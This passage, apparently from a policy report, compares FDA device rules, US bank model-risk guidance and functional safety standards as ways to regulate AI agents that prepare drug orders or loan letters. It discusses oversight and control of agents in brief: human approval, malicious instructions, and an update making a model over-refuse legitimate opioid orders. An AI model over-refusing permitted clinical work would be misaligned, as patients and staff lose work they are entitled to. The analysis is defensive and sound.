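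*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising on insulin adjustments is high risk, even though the software only provides information. When software acts on its own, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. These rankings depend on sector knowledge that a horizontal standard could not supply.

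The paper proposes testing generative devices somewhat as doctors are tested, with standard examinations followed by supervised practice. The examinations would cover ten areas and test the finished device, not just its foundation model. Some areas are plainly medical, such as dosing by weight and kidney function. Others would apply equally well at a bank or a software company, such as resisting malicious instructions, giving consistent results on repeated runs, noticing when a tool has returned an error, and stopping for a human before an irreversible action. About half of the medical regulator's list isn't specific to medicine. If every regulator writes its own version of that half, vendors will face several tests for the same ability.

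The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which has a commercial interest in cheaper clearance, supports this, arguing that a study before launch captures only one version of a model. The point is sound for software that changes often. Lenz is more doubtful. She notes that the FDA has offered a similar trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. She also asks how a maker should write down what a generative device is supposed to do, since testers would otherwise have nothing to test it against. The trade would be risky as long as adverse event reports remain as poor as Babic and colleagues found them.

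The paper's discussion of agents is mostly questions. Covington says the paper proposes no separate framework for agents, and that formal policy on generative AI could be months or years away. The FDA held its first advisory meeting on generative AI devices in November 2024. Two years later it has no rules for them, though it has a good list of the problems and more than 500 comments, by RAPS's count in *GenAI*.

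### The hospital's ordering agent

It isn't clear whether the hospital's agent in the running example, which prepares medication orders for a prescriber to sign, is a device. It works with ordinary medical information and serves a professional, and since January a single recommendation is less of an obstacle. But whether the prescriber can really review the basis for each order depends on what the agent displays, and an order that needs only a signature is arguably more than a recommendation. On the FDA's first axis, preparing the order probably counts as action under supervision.

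Suppose that it is a device. A wrong dose of a blood thinner can kill, so the software would fall in Class C under IEC 62304 unless something outside it reliably stops such orders. ISO 14971 would then make the vendor estimate how often errors reach patients. Take some invented numbers: the agent prepares 1,000 orders a day, 0.5% contain a wrong dose, prescribers catch nine in ten of those, and one in twenty of the rest does harm. The expected harm is

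1,000 × 0.005 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.025 patients a day,

or about nine a year. If prescribers start to sign out of habit and catch only six in ten, the figure rises to about 37 a year, although the software is exactly the same.

Device regulation is at its best here. It requires the vendor to treat the signature as a safety control and provide evidence that it works. It links each hazard to a control and each control to a test, so an investigator can later find out which one failed. The calculation would work just as well for loan files. Medicine adds the definition of harm, the severity of each error and some idea of how many errors are tolerable.

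The agent's range of uses fits device regulation less well. The FDA regulates software by function, so it could assess the agent's medication ordering without assessing its room bookings. But a user can move between functions within a conversation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes the FDA's concern about exchanges that become more directive as they go on. A conversation that starts with a question about a drug's side effects can end with a changed medication order, and a test of single answers would miss that.

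### When the supplier changes the model

The vendor in the example builds its agent on another company's model. Device standards already cover bought-in parts. ISO 13485 calls for a written agreement, where applicable, that the supplier will notify the maker of relevant changes, and IEC 62304 requires the maker to record the version of any outside software it uses. Both work well for a database that the maker installs and controls, but badly for a model that runs on the supplier's computers and that the supplier can change overnight.

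Such a change can matter even if the model gets better on average. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists refusals, content policies and output format among the things a third-party model can affect. If an update made the model refuse more questions about opioids, an agent that had worked well on a cancer ward might stop preparing legitimate orders.

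The FDA holds the device maker responsible, and asks in its paper what contracts and technical controls would help. It also suggests a voluntary master file, in which a model developer would give the FDA confidential information that device makers could cite. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that a file would not authorise the model. The idea is useful, but the FDA concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Hospitals are a small part of a general model developer's business. A developer's commitment to keep old versions available and announce changes would also help banks and software companies, so it makes more sense to ask for it once, across sectors, than to have a medical regulator negotiate it alone.

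### Tools that nobody sells as devices

Device law depends on intended purpose, and the vendor in the example declares only "office and technical work". The hospital connects the drug list and writes the instructions for preparing orders. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* interprets the discussion paper as a sign that the FDA will look at substance and context rather than labels. That approach would cover a vendor that markets an ordering tool as an information service. It is less likely to cover one that sells the same general agent to everyone and makes no medical claims.

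Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" and that many firms are keeping to administrative work until the rules are clearer. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but asks the FDA not to apply them to tools outside the legal definition of a device.

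The exclusion is reasonable for a program that books rooms, but much harder to defend for a general agent that a hospital has set up to prepare drug orders. The patient faces the same danger as from a cleared product, without the risk file, the version records or the duty to report injuries. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres like hers examine AI tools closely themselves. A small hospital without the staff to do this would depend on whatever the vendor had tested for all its customers.

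## What did SR 11-7 do for bank models, and why does its replacement leave agents out?

US bank supervisors describe how a bank should check its own models, and their examiners then look at how well it does so. Unlike the FDA with medical devices, they don't clear a lending model before a bank uses it. From April 2011 to April 2026, their main guidance on these checks was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC wrote together. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and also supervises banks, adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

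Regulators issued the guidance in response to the 2008 financial crisis. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* recounts that before the crash, banks relied on complex models that underestimated how much losses would move together under stress, and too few people were in a position to question them.

### What SR 11-7 asked of a bank

SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be based on judgment, but the output had to be quantitative. Credit scoring counted, and so did forecasting how many depositors would leave if interest rates rose.

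Model risk had two sources. A model could contain a fundamental error in its mathematics, data or code, or people could misuse a sound model, for example by applying a score built for car loans to mortgages.

SR 11-7's main safeguard was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who can get a model changed. Orrick reports that it depended on "incentives, competence, and influence". A validator whose bonus depends on launching the model has the wrong incentives. One who can't follow the mathematics lacks competence, and one the head of lending can overrule at will lacks influence.

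A bank also kept an inventory of its models that listed each one's purpose, owner and latest validation. Validation consisted of checking whether the design made sense (conceptual soundness), checking that the model kept working as conditions changed (ongoing monitoring), and comparing its estimates with what happened (outcomes analysis).

### Validating a credit score

Suppose the bank in the running example uses a simple model to estimate the probability *p* that an applicant for a car loan will default within a year. All the numbers here are invented:

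ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −4 + 3 × (share of income spent on debt) + 0.8 × (recent missed payments)

An applicant who spends 40% of her income on debt and has missed one payment gets a score of −4 + 1.2 + 0.8 = −2, which corresponds to a default probability of about 12%. Without the missed payment, it would be about 6%.

To check conceptual soundness, the validators ask why these two variables are in the formula and whether the relationship holds for people with very low incomes. They also look at the data, which show repayment only for people the bank lent to and so provide no direct evidence about the people it turned away. If the data come from years of low unemployment, the estimates may be too optimistic for a recession.

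Ongoing monitoring starts once the model is in use. Loans take months to go bad, so the validators first check whether the borrowers have changed. When the bank built the model, 65% of borrowers fell in the low-risk band, 25% in the middle and 10% in the high-risk band. Now the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. Lenders often summarise such a shift with the population stability index, which sums (share now − share then) × ln(share now / share then) across the bands. Here the index is 0.12, and a common rule of thumb is to investigate anything above 0.1.

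A year later, the bank can carry out the outcomes analysis on 10,000 loans:

| Risk band | Loans | Predicted default rate | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5,000 | 1% | 50 | 54 |
| Middle | 3,000 | 3% | 90 | 97 |
| High | 2,000 | 8% | 160 | 236 |

The model still ranks borrowers correctly. Chance could easily explain the small excess of defaults in the first two bands, but it can't plausibly explain the excess in the third. If borrowers defaulted independently, the standard deviation there would be about 12 defaults, and the model predicted 76 too few. The bank is therefore charging its riskiest borrowers too little. The validators might trace this to a new broker who doesn't check incomes, and would then ask for a recalibration or a limit on the broker's loans. They need influence because the sales team earns money from those loans.

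### What the guidance achieved

SR 11-7 made such routines normal at US banks. Orrick says it led to substantial spending on validation cycles, documentation and the organisation of model risk teams. It is hard to tell how many losses this prevented because, unlike medical device recalls, banks' validation reports and examiners' findings are mostly confidential.

The main complaint was that examiners treated guidance as a set of rules. In 2025 the OCC had to clarify that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, according to American Banker. In a comment to the White House science office, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) also complained that supervisors interpreted and applied the guidance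 inconsistently, which it said held back AI. The association still said the principles should apply to banks' adoption of AI and to their AI vendors.

### The 2026 replacement

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve calls the new guidance SR 26-2, and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant to | Banks with at least $1 billion in assets | Banks with over $30 billion in assets |
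| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that fits the definition | Only complex ones; excludes simple arithmetic and most fixed-rule software |
| Who validates | Detailed advice on reporting lines and pay | The quality of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
| How often | A review at least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

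Under the new approach, a bank decides how closely to scrutinize a model based on its inherent risk and its materiality. Inherent risk grows with the model's complexity and with weaknesses in its data. Materiality combines the model's purpose with the bank's exposure, such as the size of the loan book that depends on the model. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may do little more than list it and monitor its performance. The car loan score would get full scrutiny if the loan book were large. This is sensible, since under the old regime a validator could spend weeks on a spreadsheet that nobody relied on.

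SR 26-2 also defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", while SR 11-7's definition included adverse consequences of any kind. A model that wrongly rejects good applicants harms them whether or not the bank loses money. On the day SR 26-2 came out, the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models, which had an appendix on compliance. Discrimination law still protects applicants, but the model guidance now gives validators less reason to look for this kind of harm.

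SR 26-2 is guidance, so it does not bind banks. The ABA welcomed the change. Its magazine, the ABA Banking Journal (2026), quotes the group's president pointing out that the old guidance predated generative AI.

### The footnote on agents

In a footnote, the Federal Reserve says generative and agentic AI models are "not within the scope of this guidance" because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

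The next sentence says a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for anything the document doesn't cover. The bank therefore still has to control its agents, but SR 26-2 doesn't specify how. The bank has to rely on its general arrangements for operational risk, security, suppliers and legal compliance. Other AI stays in scope, so a machine-learning credit score needs validation like any other model.

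A single loan application can involve both a scoring model that SR 26-2 covers and an agent that it leaves out. Suppose the bank's agent enters an applicant's income from her payslip, but mistakes two weeks' pay for a month's. Her debt payments then appear to take up 87% of her income instead of 40%, and the model puts her chance of default at 35% instead of 12%. The model worked correctly, but the agent gave it the wrong income. A good validator would find the error, because SR 26-2 treats the quality of a model's inputs as part of its risk, but one who reads the footnote excluding agents literally might not check what the agent entered.

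### What has followed

In April the agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". Such a request creates no rules but lets agencies gather comments before deciding whether to act (The Daily Record, 2026). The request was still only planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

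Examiners did not wait for it and were asking about AI in routine bank examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cited Reuters. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve and two other top US regulators were asking banks about their use of advanced models. According to its sources, the questions included whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems.

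Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported that state regulators supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners in September. On the industry side, the American Bankers Association lists 2026 papers by a financial sector council on AI risk management, identity controls and other subjects.

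The OCC went furthest among the federal agencies. On 4 November it issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is a term the OCC now uses for AI, following an executive order. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, which SR 26-2 leaves out, and covers sixteen areas of control, from permitted use to internal audit.

The central idea of OCC (2026) is that controls should grow with the consequences of an agent's failure or misuse. It suggests classifying a use by those consequences, by how much agency the bank hands over and by how closely people oversee it, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Under SR 26-2, by contrast, simple rule-based software usually isn't a model. The OCC's approach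 is better for a technology that acts, because a wrong payment costs the same whatever software sent it.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes what an examiner might look for. Before deployment, a bank may write down an agent's purpose, the systems it can access, the actions it can take and when a person must step in. The framework distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an action before it happens, from a human on the loop, who watches and can intervene. It also treats an agent's permissions as part of what an attacker could exploit.

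Morrison Foerster stresses that none of this binds banks or creates new expectations. The framework also comes only from the OCC, so a bank under another supervisor may face different questions about the same agent. Some politicians want much more oversight. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general have asked Congress to take the opposite approach from the federal agencies, which excluded agents. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks.

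### Supervisors in Britain and Singapore

Other supervisors define models more broadly. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its model risk principles in 2023 in a statement known as SS1/23. Its definition of a model resembles the one in SR 11-7 but allows qualitative as well as quantitative outputs. A language model's summary of a loan file could therefore count as a model output under SS1/23, though it would not have met the SR 11-7 definition even before the exclusion. SS1/23 doesn't set out rules for agents, and an action such as sending a letter still doesn't fit its definition neatly.

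In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions, explicitly covering generative AI and AI agents as well as older kinds of AI. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. These are much the same tools as in SR 11-7, applied to a wider class of systems.

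Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are also pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because they fear that advances in AI could disrupt markets sooner than expected.

### Failure to adapt, or sensible patience?

One possible reason for the exclusion is that SR 11-7's approach could not be extended to agents. Its definition of a model depended on quantitative estimates, but agents produce actions. It also assumed separate models, each with an owner and a validator. American Banker points out that when several agents work in one process, one agent's output becomes the next one's input and errors spread. The agencies had fifteen years to revise the guidance, and when they did, they removed a framework that fitted agents badly without adding one that covers them.

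The supervisors may instead have been right to wait. Detailed rules written in April 2026 might have described agents that banks had stopped using by the autumn. American Banker concedes that rigid use of SR 11-7 on language models was already slowing careful projects. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, reads the regulators as signalling that fast progress makes definitive guidance impractical, but argues that banks must still face the risks. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

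Waiting was reasonable for validation methods, because nobody had a settled way to validate an agent in April and a bad method would have produced a lot of paperwork and false confidence. Waiting is harder to defend for the rest of SR 11-7. A bank can list its agents, name an owner for each and give somebody the power to switch them off, however quickly the technology changes. Singapore had proposed an inventory that included agents five months before the US agencies excluded them. The OCC produced a framework less than seven months after the exclusion, without the promised request for information, and much of it could have been in the April guidance.

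So the sector regime adapted late and only in part, which is mixed evidence for the claim that sector supervisors keep up with technology because they know their field. Knowledge of banking helped the OCC identify lending and payments as uses where mistakes matter. But its questions about permissions, human approval and recovery require no knowledge of lending and would apply equally well to a hospital.

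### The bank's loan agent

If SR 11-7 had covered the bank's loan agent, the validators would have struggled with the first step, because they can't examine the design or training data of a model that belongs to the vendor's supplier. SR 26-2 recognises this problem for ordinary vendor models, but still recommends that a bank learn what it can about the design and development data, and monitor the results. That often works for a credit score from a specialist firm, which sells to banks and expects such questions. A general model developer has less reason to answer them, as the FDA also found with device makers' suppliers.

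Outcomes analysis is harder still, because a letter to an applicant has no later result to compare it with. If the agent asks an applicant for a document she doesn't need to provide and she gives up, the bank sees only an abandoned application, and the harm to her may never appear in the data.

The validators can test the agent on old files instead, but even if it handles 300 files without sending a wrong letter, its true error rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials). At that rate, an agent sending 200 letters a day would get two of them wrong. The bank would also have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.

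On the first reading, this shows that the regime had run out of methods. Two of the three parts of validation give weak results for the agent, and the third, ongoing monitoring, finds errors only after they reach an applicant. On the second reading, the exclusion meant that the bank didn't have to write a long validation report that couldn't have shown much, and could instead put the effort into limiting what the agent can do. Both are true of this bank, but the second depends on the bank using that freedom. A badly run bank could read the footnote as permission to do nothing, and because supervisors would have fewer grounds to criticize it, it might get away with this until something went wrong.

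A well-run bank would start with how easily each of the agent's actions can be reversed. A misread payslip is easy to correct if someone checks the figure before it goes into the score. A letter can't be recalled, so the bank might have a person approve every letter at first, and later let the agent send routine ones alone while staff review a sample. The agent should have no permission to reject an application, whatever its instructions contain. The bank can enforce all of this in its own software without access to the inner workings of the supplier's model.

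The bank can't pass much of the remaining risk to others. According to American Banker, vendor contracts cap liability at twelve months of fees, and since January 2026 insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. The agencies are also revising their guidance on suppliers, and in November they extended the comment period on the proposal, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). That guidance could matter more to this bank than SR 26-2, because a supplier owns the part of the agent that the bank's validators can't inspect.

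## What do general software and functional safety standards show?

IEC 61508 began as a horizontal standard, unlike medical device rules and bank guidance, which each began inside one sector. Several industries later wrote their own versions of IEC 61508. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published the standard in 1998 and last revised it in 2010. It deals with functional safety, the part of safety that depends on an electronic or software system working correctly, such as a light curtain that stops a press when someone reaches in. Engineers follow it worldwide, according to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022). However, it isn't a harmonised European standard, so following it brings no presumption of conformity.

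### From a hazard to a failure target

IEC 61508 separates dangerous equipment from the system that protects people from it. Engineers work through these steps:

1. They list the ways the equipment could cause harm, including through foreseeable misuse.
2. They estimate how often each kind of harm would occur and how severe it would be, and compare the result with a tolerable level of risk.
3. If the risk is too high, they change the design. If that isn't enough, they add a safety function, an action such as closing a valve that brings the equipment to a safe state.
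4. They work out how reliable the safety function has to be. The answer falls into one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest.
5. They build, test and maintain the safety function with methods that become more demanding at each level.

Each level has numerical limits. Pepperl+Fuchs, which makes industrial sensors, lists the limits for safety functions that act at most once a year, and Pilz's *IEC 62061* lists the hourly limits up to SIL 3.

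| Level | Acts once a year or less: chance of failing when needed | Acts more often: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

IEC 61508, a horizontal standard, defines the levels but leaves people who know a sector, such as refining or rail, to decide which level a particular hazard needs. Under the draft third edition, as described in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, that choice "must be based on detailed information and knowledge of the sector application". Bisconti and Galisai's sector profiles for AI would divide the work similarly.

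### A petrol tank that overflows

In December 2005, petrol overflowed from a storage tank at Buncefield in England, formed a vapour cloud and exploded. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) works through a similar accident at a fictional site. Chambers works for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), but the numbers are only illustrative. Ships fill the tank 50 times a year, and the maximum tolerable frequency of such an explosion is once in ten million years.

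One possible cause is that staff open the valves to the wrong tank. If they do this once in 200 fills, it happens 0.25 times a year. An explosion also requires the vapour to ignite (probability 0.8) in calm weather (0.03). Three protections have to fail as well, each with a probability of 0.1: an alarm that alerts an operator, a second operator's check of the level, and an automatic trip. The expected frequency is

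0.25 × 0.8 × 0.03 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000006 explosions a year, or six per million years.

Chambers does the same for four other causes and adds them up:

| Cause | Explosions per million years |
|---|---|
| The level gauge sticks or reads low | 3.3 |
| Staff open the valves to the wrong tank | 6.0 |
| Staff miscalculate the free space | 6.0 |
| The ship sends too much petrol | 6.0 |
| The inlet valve fails to close | 0.7 |
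| Total | About 22 |

The tolerable rate is 0.1 per million years. The site therefore needs a further safety system that fails on at most 0.1 / 21.9 = 0.0046 of demands, or about one in 220, which is SIL 2. An engineer who looked only at the largest single cause would have calculated 0.1 / 6 = 0.017 and chosen SIL 1.

An alarm gives no protection against a stuck gauge if it takes its reading from that gauge. Agents raise the same problem. When a model checks its own letters, the vendor can't claim the full benefit of a second check, because the misunderstanding that produced a wrong letter may also lead the model to approve it.

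The example also gives reason for caution about relying on human approval. In its guidance, HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly one time in ten. After Buncefield, the Process Safety Leadership Group concluded in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) that an overfill system that relies on an operator is unlikely to qualify above SIL 1. It preferred automatic systems that are physically and electrically separate from the tank gauge. The earlier hospital example used the same failure rate as HSE, assuming that prescribers catch nine wrong doses in ten. A standard for agents that treats human approval as a near-perfect safeguard would be far more optimistic than the process industry.

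### How each industry adapted the standard

IEC 61511, the standard for process plants, stays close to the original. It keeps the four levels but is written for companies that design plants, mostly from bought components, and run them. It also limits how much risk reduction a company can claim for equipment that doesn't conform to the standard. The alarm and trip in Chambers's example don't conform, so each can count for at most a tenfold reduction. A similar limit for agents would stop a vendor from arguing that a good test score makes other safeguards unnecessary.

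ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, replaces SILs with automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D. Engineers rate how severe the injuries could be, how often drivers are in the situation and how easily a driver could keep control. Steering that locks at motorway speed gets ASIL D because it could kill, could happen on almost any trip and leaves the driver little chance of keeping control. If most drivers could still keep control, it would get C. Engineers don't derive the ASIL from a failure rate, but ISO 26262 does offer target values for hardware failures. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* therefore overstates the case for hardware when it stresses that the standard sets no precise failure probabilities.

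Controllability would be a useful measure for agents. A drug order that waits an hour for a signature is easier to control than a payment that leaves the bank immediately, even if the agent gets both wrong equally often.

The railway standards, EN 50126 and its companions, keep the SILs but express targets as hourly rates, because signalling works continuously. They also require a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that an independent assessor reviews. Machinery has two overlapping scales, SILs 1 to 3 in IEC 62061 and performance levels a to e in ISO 13849.

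Aviation developed its software standard separately. RTCA, a US industry body, published the first version of DO-178 in the early 1980s, well before IEC 61508, and the current version, DO-178C, in 2011. Engineers classify software by what its failure could do to the aircraft, from Level E (no effect) to Level A (catastrophic). Level A software must meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 for Level D. At Level A, testers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the software applies the brakes only when the wheels are down and the aircraft is on the ground, they need one pair of tests in which only the wheel position changes and another in which only the ground signal changes.

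Under aviation rules, a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, but DO-178C doesn't convert this into a failure rate for software. IEC 61508 and, in medicine, IEC 62304 also rely on stricter software development methods rather than a measured failure rate. The difficulty of giving software a failure rate therefore probably comes from software itself, not from how any one industry regulates it.

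### What the industries could share

A common parent standard makes parts easier to reuse. A manufacturer can have a sensor or an operating system assessed once against IEC 61508 and sell it to several industries, with a manual that states the conditions for safe use. Gofore (2025) reports that outside organisations such as the TÜVs, testing companies founded in Germany, often carry out these assessments.

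Parts built to a sector's version of a standard are harder to reuse in other sectors. ISO 26262 allows car makers to accept elements developed elsewhere, but industries have not agreed on criteria for using automotive software in other sectors. *Mapping to IEC 61508 software developed to ISO 26262* tries to address this problem. An ASIL depends partly on what a driver can do, so it has no exact equivalent among the SILs used in a chemical plant. Agent components would be hard to reuse for the same reason. A tool that holds an agent's actions for approval could serve both a hospital and a bank if the two sectors set different thresholds on one scale, but probably not if each sector invented its own scale.

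### Basic, group and product standards

Standards bodies already have rules for combining general and specific standards. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, describes a hierarchy of three types. Basic safety standards, such as IEC 61508, contain concepts and requirements for a wide range of products. Group standards cover a family of products that several committees deal with, and product standards cover a single product or a narrow family. Each more specific standard should refer to the general ones instead of repeating them.

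Machinery has the most developed version. Its layers are:

- **Type A:** general principles for all machines, in ISO 12100.
- **Type B:** one safety aspect, such as noise, or one safeguard, such as a two-hand control, for many machines.
- **Type C:** detailed requirements for one machine or group of machines.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2012), or Guide 78, sets out how type A, B and C standards fit together. A type C standard must add something to the type A and B standards. For example, if a type B standard offers one table of distances for low risks and another for high risks, the type C standard must state which to use. It may also depart from a type A or B requirement, but the committee must justify the departure and record the reason. The type C standard then takes precedence for machines built to it. When a requirement would suit more than one type of machine, the committee must consider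 creating a type B standard.

This arrangement largely answers the objection that horizontal standards are too blunt, because a specialist committee can override a general rule that doesn't fit. The committee must also explain its reasons, which the US bank agencies did only briefly when they excluded agents. Guide 78 partly supports the agencies' caution, because it requires committees to consider whether a new technology is stable and established enough to standardise.

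Giving sector-specific standards priority over general ones doesn't settle conflicts between two sector-specific standards. For example, a clinic's agent that books an operation and drafts a loan could fall under both a health standard and a lending standard, with neither taking priority over the other.

Guide 51 also ranks ways to reduce risk. Designers should first remove the hazard, then add guards, and only then rely on information for users, because guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. This ranking also works well for agents. A bank that doesn't let its loan agent reject applicants has removed a hazard. Software that holds the agent's letters until someone approves them is a guard, and a notice telling staff to check the agent's work is information.

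### Software standards without failure targets

Much general software has no failure target. The 2017 edition of ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, an international standard on the software life cycle, describes thirty processes, from agreeing a contract to retiring the product. NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) recommends practices for protecting code, producing secure software and responding to vulnerabilities, and companies choose how to carry them out.

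| Standard | What an auditor can check | What compliance leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 | Whether the company follows the processes it claims, for example by recording what each release contains | How often the software fails |
| NIST's SSDF | Whether developers review or scan code, protect releases from tampering and handle reported vulnerabilities | How many vulnerabilities remain |
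| IEC 61508 | Whether the hardware's calculated failure rate meets the target, and whether developers used the methods for the required level | How often the software fails |
| DO-178C | Whether the software meets each objective, including test coverage | The probability that the software fails |

These process standards suit the software company in the running example because it can apply the same review to a change whether an employee or an agent wrote it. But under the SSDF, the company decides how independent a reviewer must be. An agent could write a change and a second copy of the same agent could approve it, and the auditor would still find complete review records. DO-178C is stricter. For the most critical software, it requires someone other than the developer to verify many of the objectives.

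The SSDF and 12207 meet only part of the criterion set earlier for horizontal standards. Two auditors can agree on whether a company reviews its code without knowing whether its product is safe. IEC 61508 comes closer to meeting the criterion because it ties the evidence to a particular hazard and, for hardware, to a numerical failure target.

### Why failure targets don't fit learned behaviour

Hardware parts fail at random, for example through wear or heat. Engineers can observe thousands of identical valves, estimate a failure rate and multiply the probabilities for parts that fail independently. Software faults are systematic, meaning that the same conditions produce the same failure until somebody changes the design, so installing a second copy doesn't help. Engineers address these faults in ordinary software with careful specification, review and testing.

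Learned models undermine those methods too. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), explains why. Training data replaces a written specification, so testers have no list of required behaviours to trace. Developers can't check protections separately, because examples added to fix one fault may alter the model's behaviour elsewhere. Tests based on code structure reveal little about what the model has learned. The conditions of use may also drift from those in the training data.

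Testing on many cases only partly solves this. The bank's 300 test files could rule out only error rates above about 1%, but 30,000 test orders without a failure would lower that limit to 1 in 10,000. An agent could process that many quickly, while a tank operator could never arrange 30,000 overflows. But the result holds only if the test orders resemble the real ones, the model stays the same and nobody is looking for failures. An attacker who discovers a message that makes an agent misbehave can send it every day, so a failure that would otherwise happen one time in a million can happen daily.

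### Extending functional safety to AI

Until recently, functional safety standards offered little guidance on AI. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) found that these standards did not recommend using AI and gave no specific criteria for machine learning. The usual approach was to put conventional protection around the AI. *AI at work* (2021) reports that an international document on trustworthy AI simply referred designers of safety-critical machines to conventional safeguards such as light barriers.

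TR 5469 goes further by sorting AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review it under existing safety standards, as with a simple formula whose parameters they set by hand.
- **Class II:** existing standards cover only part of it, but additional methods can fill the gap.
- **Class III:** no known methods are sufficient.

The report combines these classes with usage levels. At level A, the AI is part of the safety system, and at level B, engineers use it only to develop that system. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the function has to act. At level D, engineers have separated the AI so that it has no effect on the safety function. For Class III, the report gives an answer only at level D. It also warns that human supervisors can add risks of their own. For example, a driver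 who hasn't noticed black ice may take over from an automated car because it seems to be driving too cautiously.

ISO and IEC are developing a three-part successor, TS 22440. The part with worked examples was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. BSI describes the draft third edition of IEC 61508 as covering Class I software, and Class II only in combination with TS 22440. The vote on that draft closed on 13 November (IEC, 2026), and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, about seventeen years after the second edition. A horizontal standard can therefore be as slow to change as the bank guidance, which lasted fifteen years. The car industry moved sooner, and since 2022 ISO 21448 has covered harm from systems that work as designed but can't cope with a situation, such as a camera dazzled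 by low sun.

### The hospital's agent under functional safety

Suppose the hospital adds a simple program that blocks any order above a drug's maximum dose and that the agent cannot change. The agent is now outside the safety function, but its mistakes determine how often the program acts, which puts the agent at level C. Its language model probably belongs in Class III, because neither the hospital nor the vendor can examine how the supplier trained it. TR 5469 has no adequate methods for a Class III model at level C.

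The hospital can still make progress if it doesn't count on the agent being reliable and uses a separate program to check each dose against a maximum. At the earlier figures of 1,000 orders a day and 0.5% wrong doses, the program might have to act up to five times a day, so the hourly limits in IEC 61508 would apply. The program is ordinary software, which engineers know how to specify and test. It would miss a dose that is below the maximum but wrong for a patient with failing kidneys, unless someone had written a rule for that.

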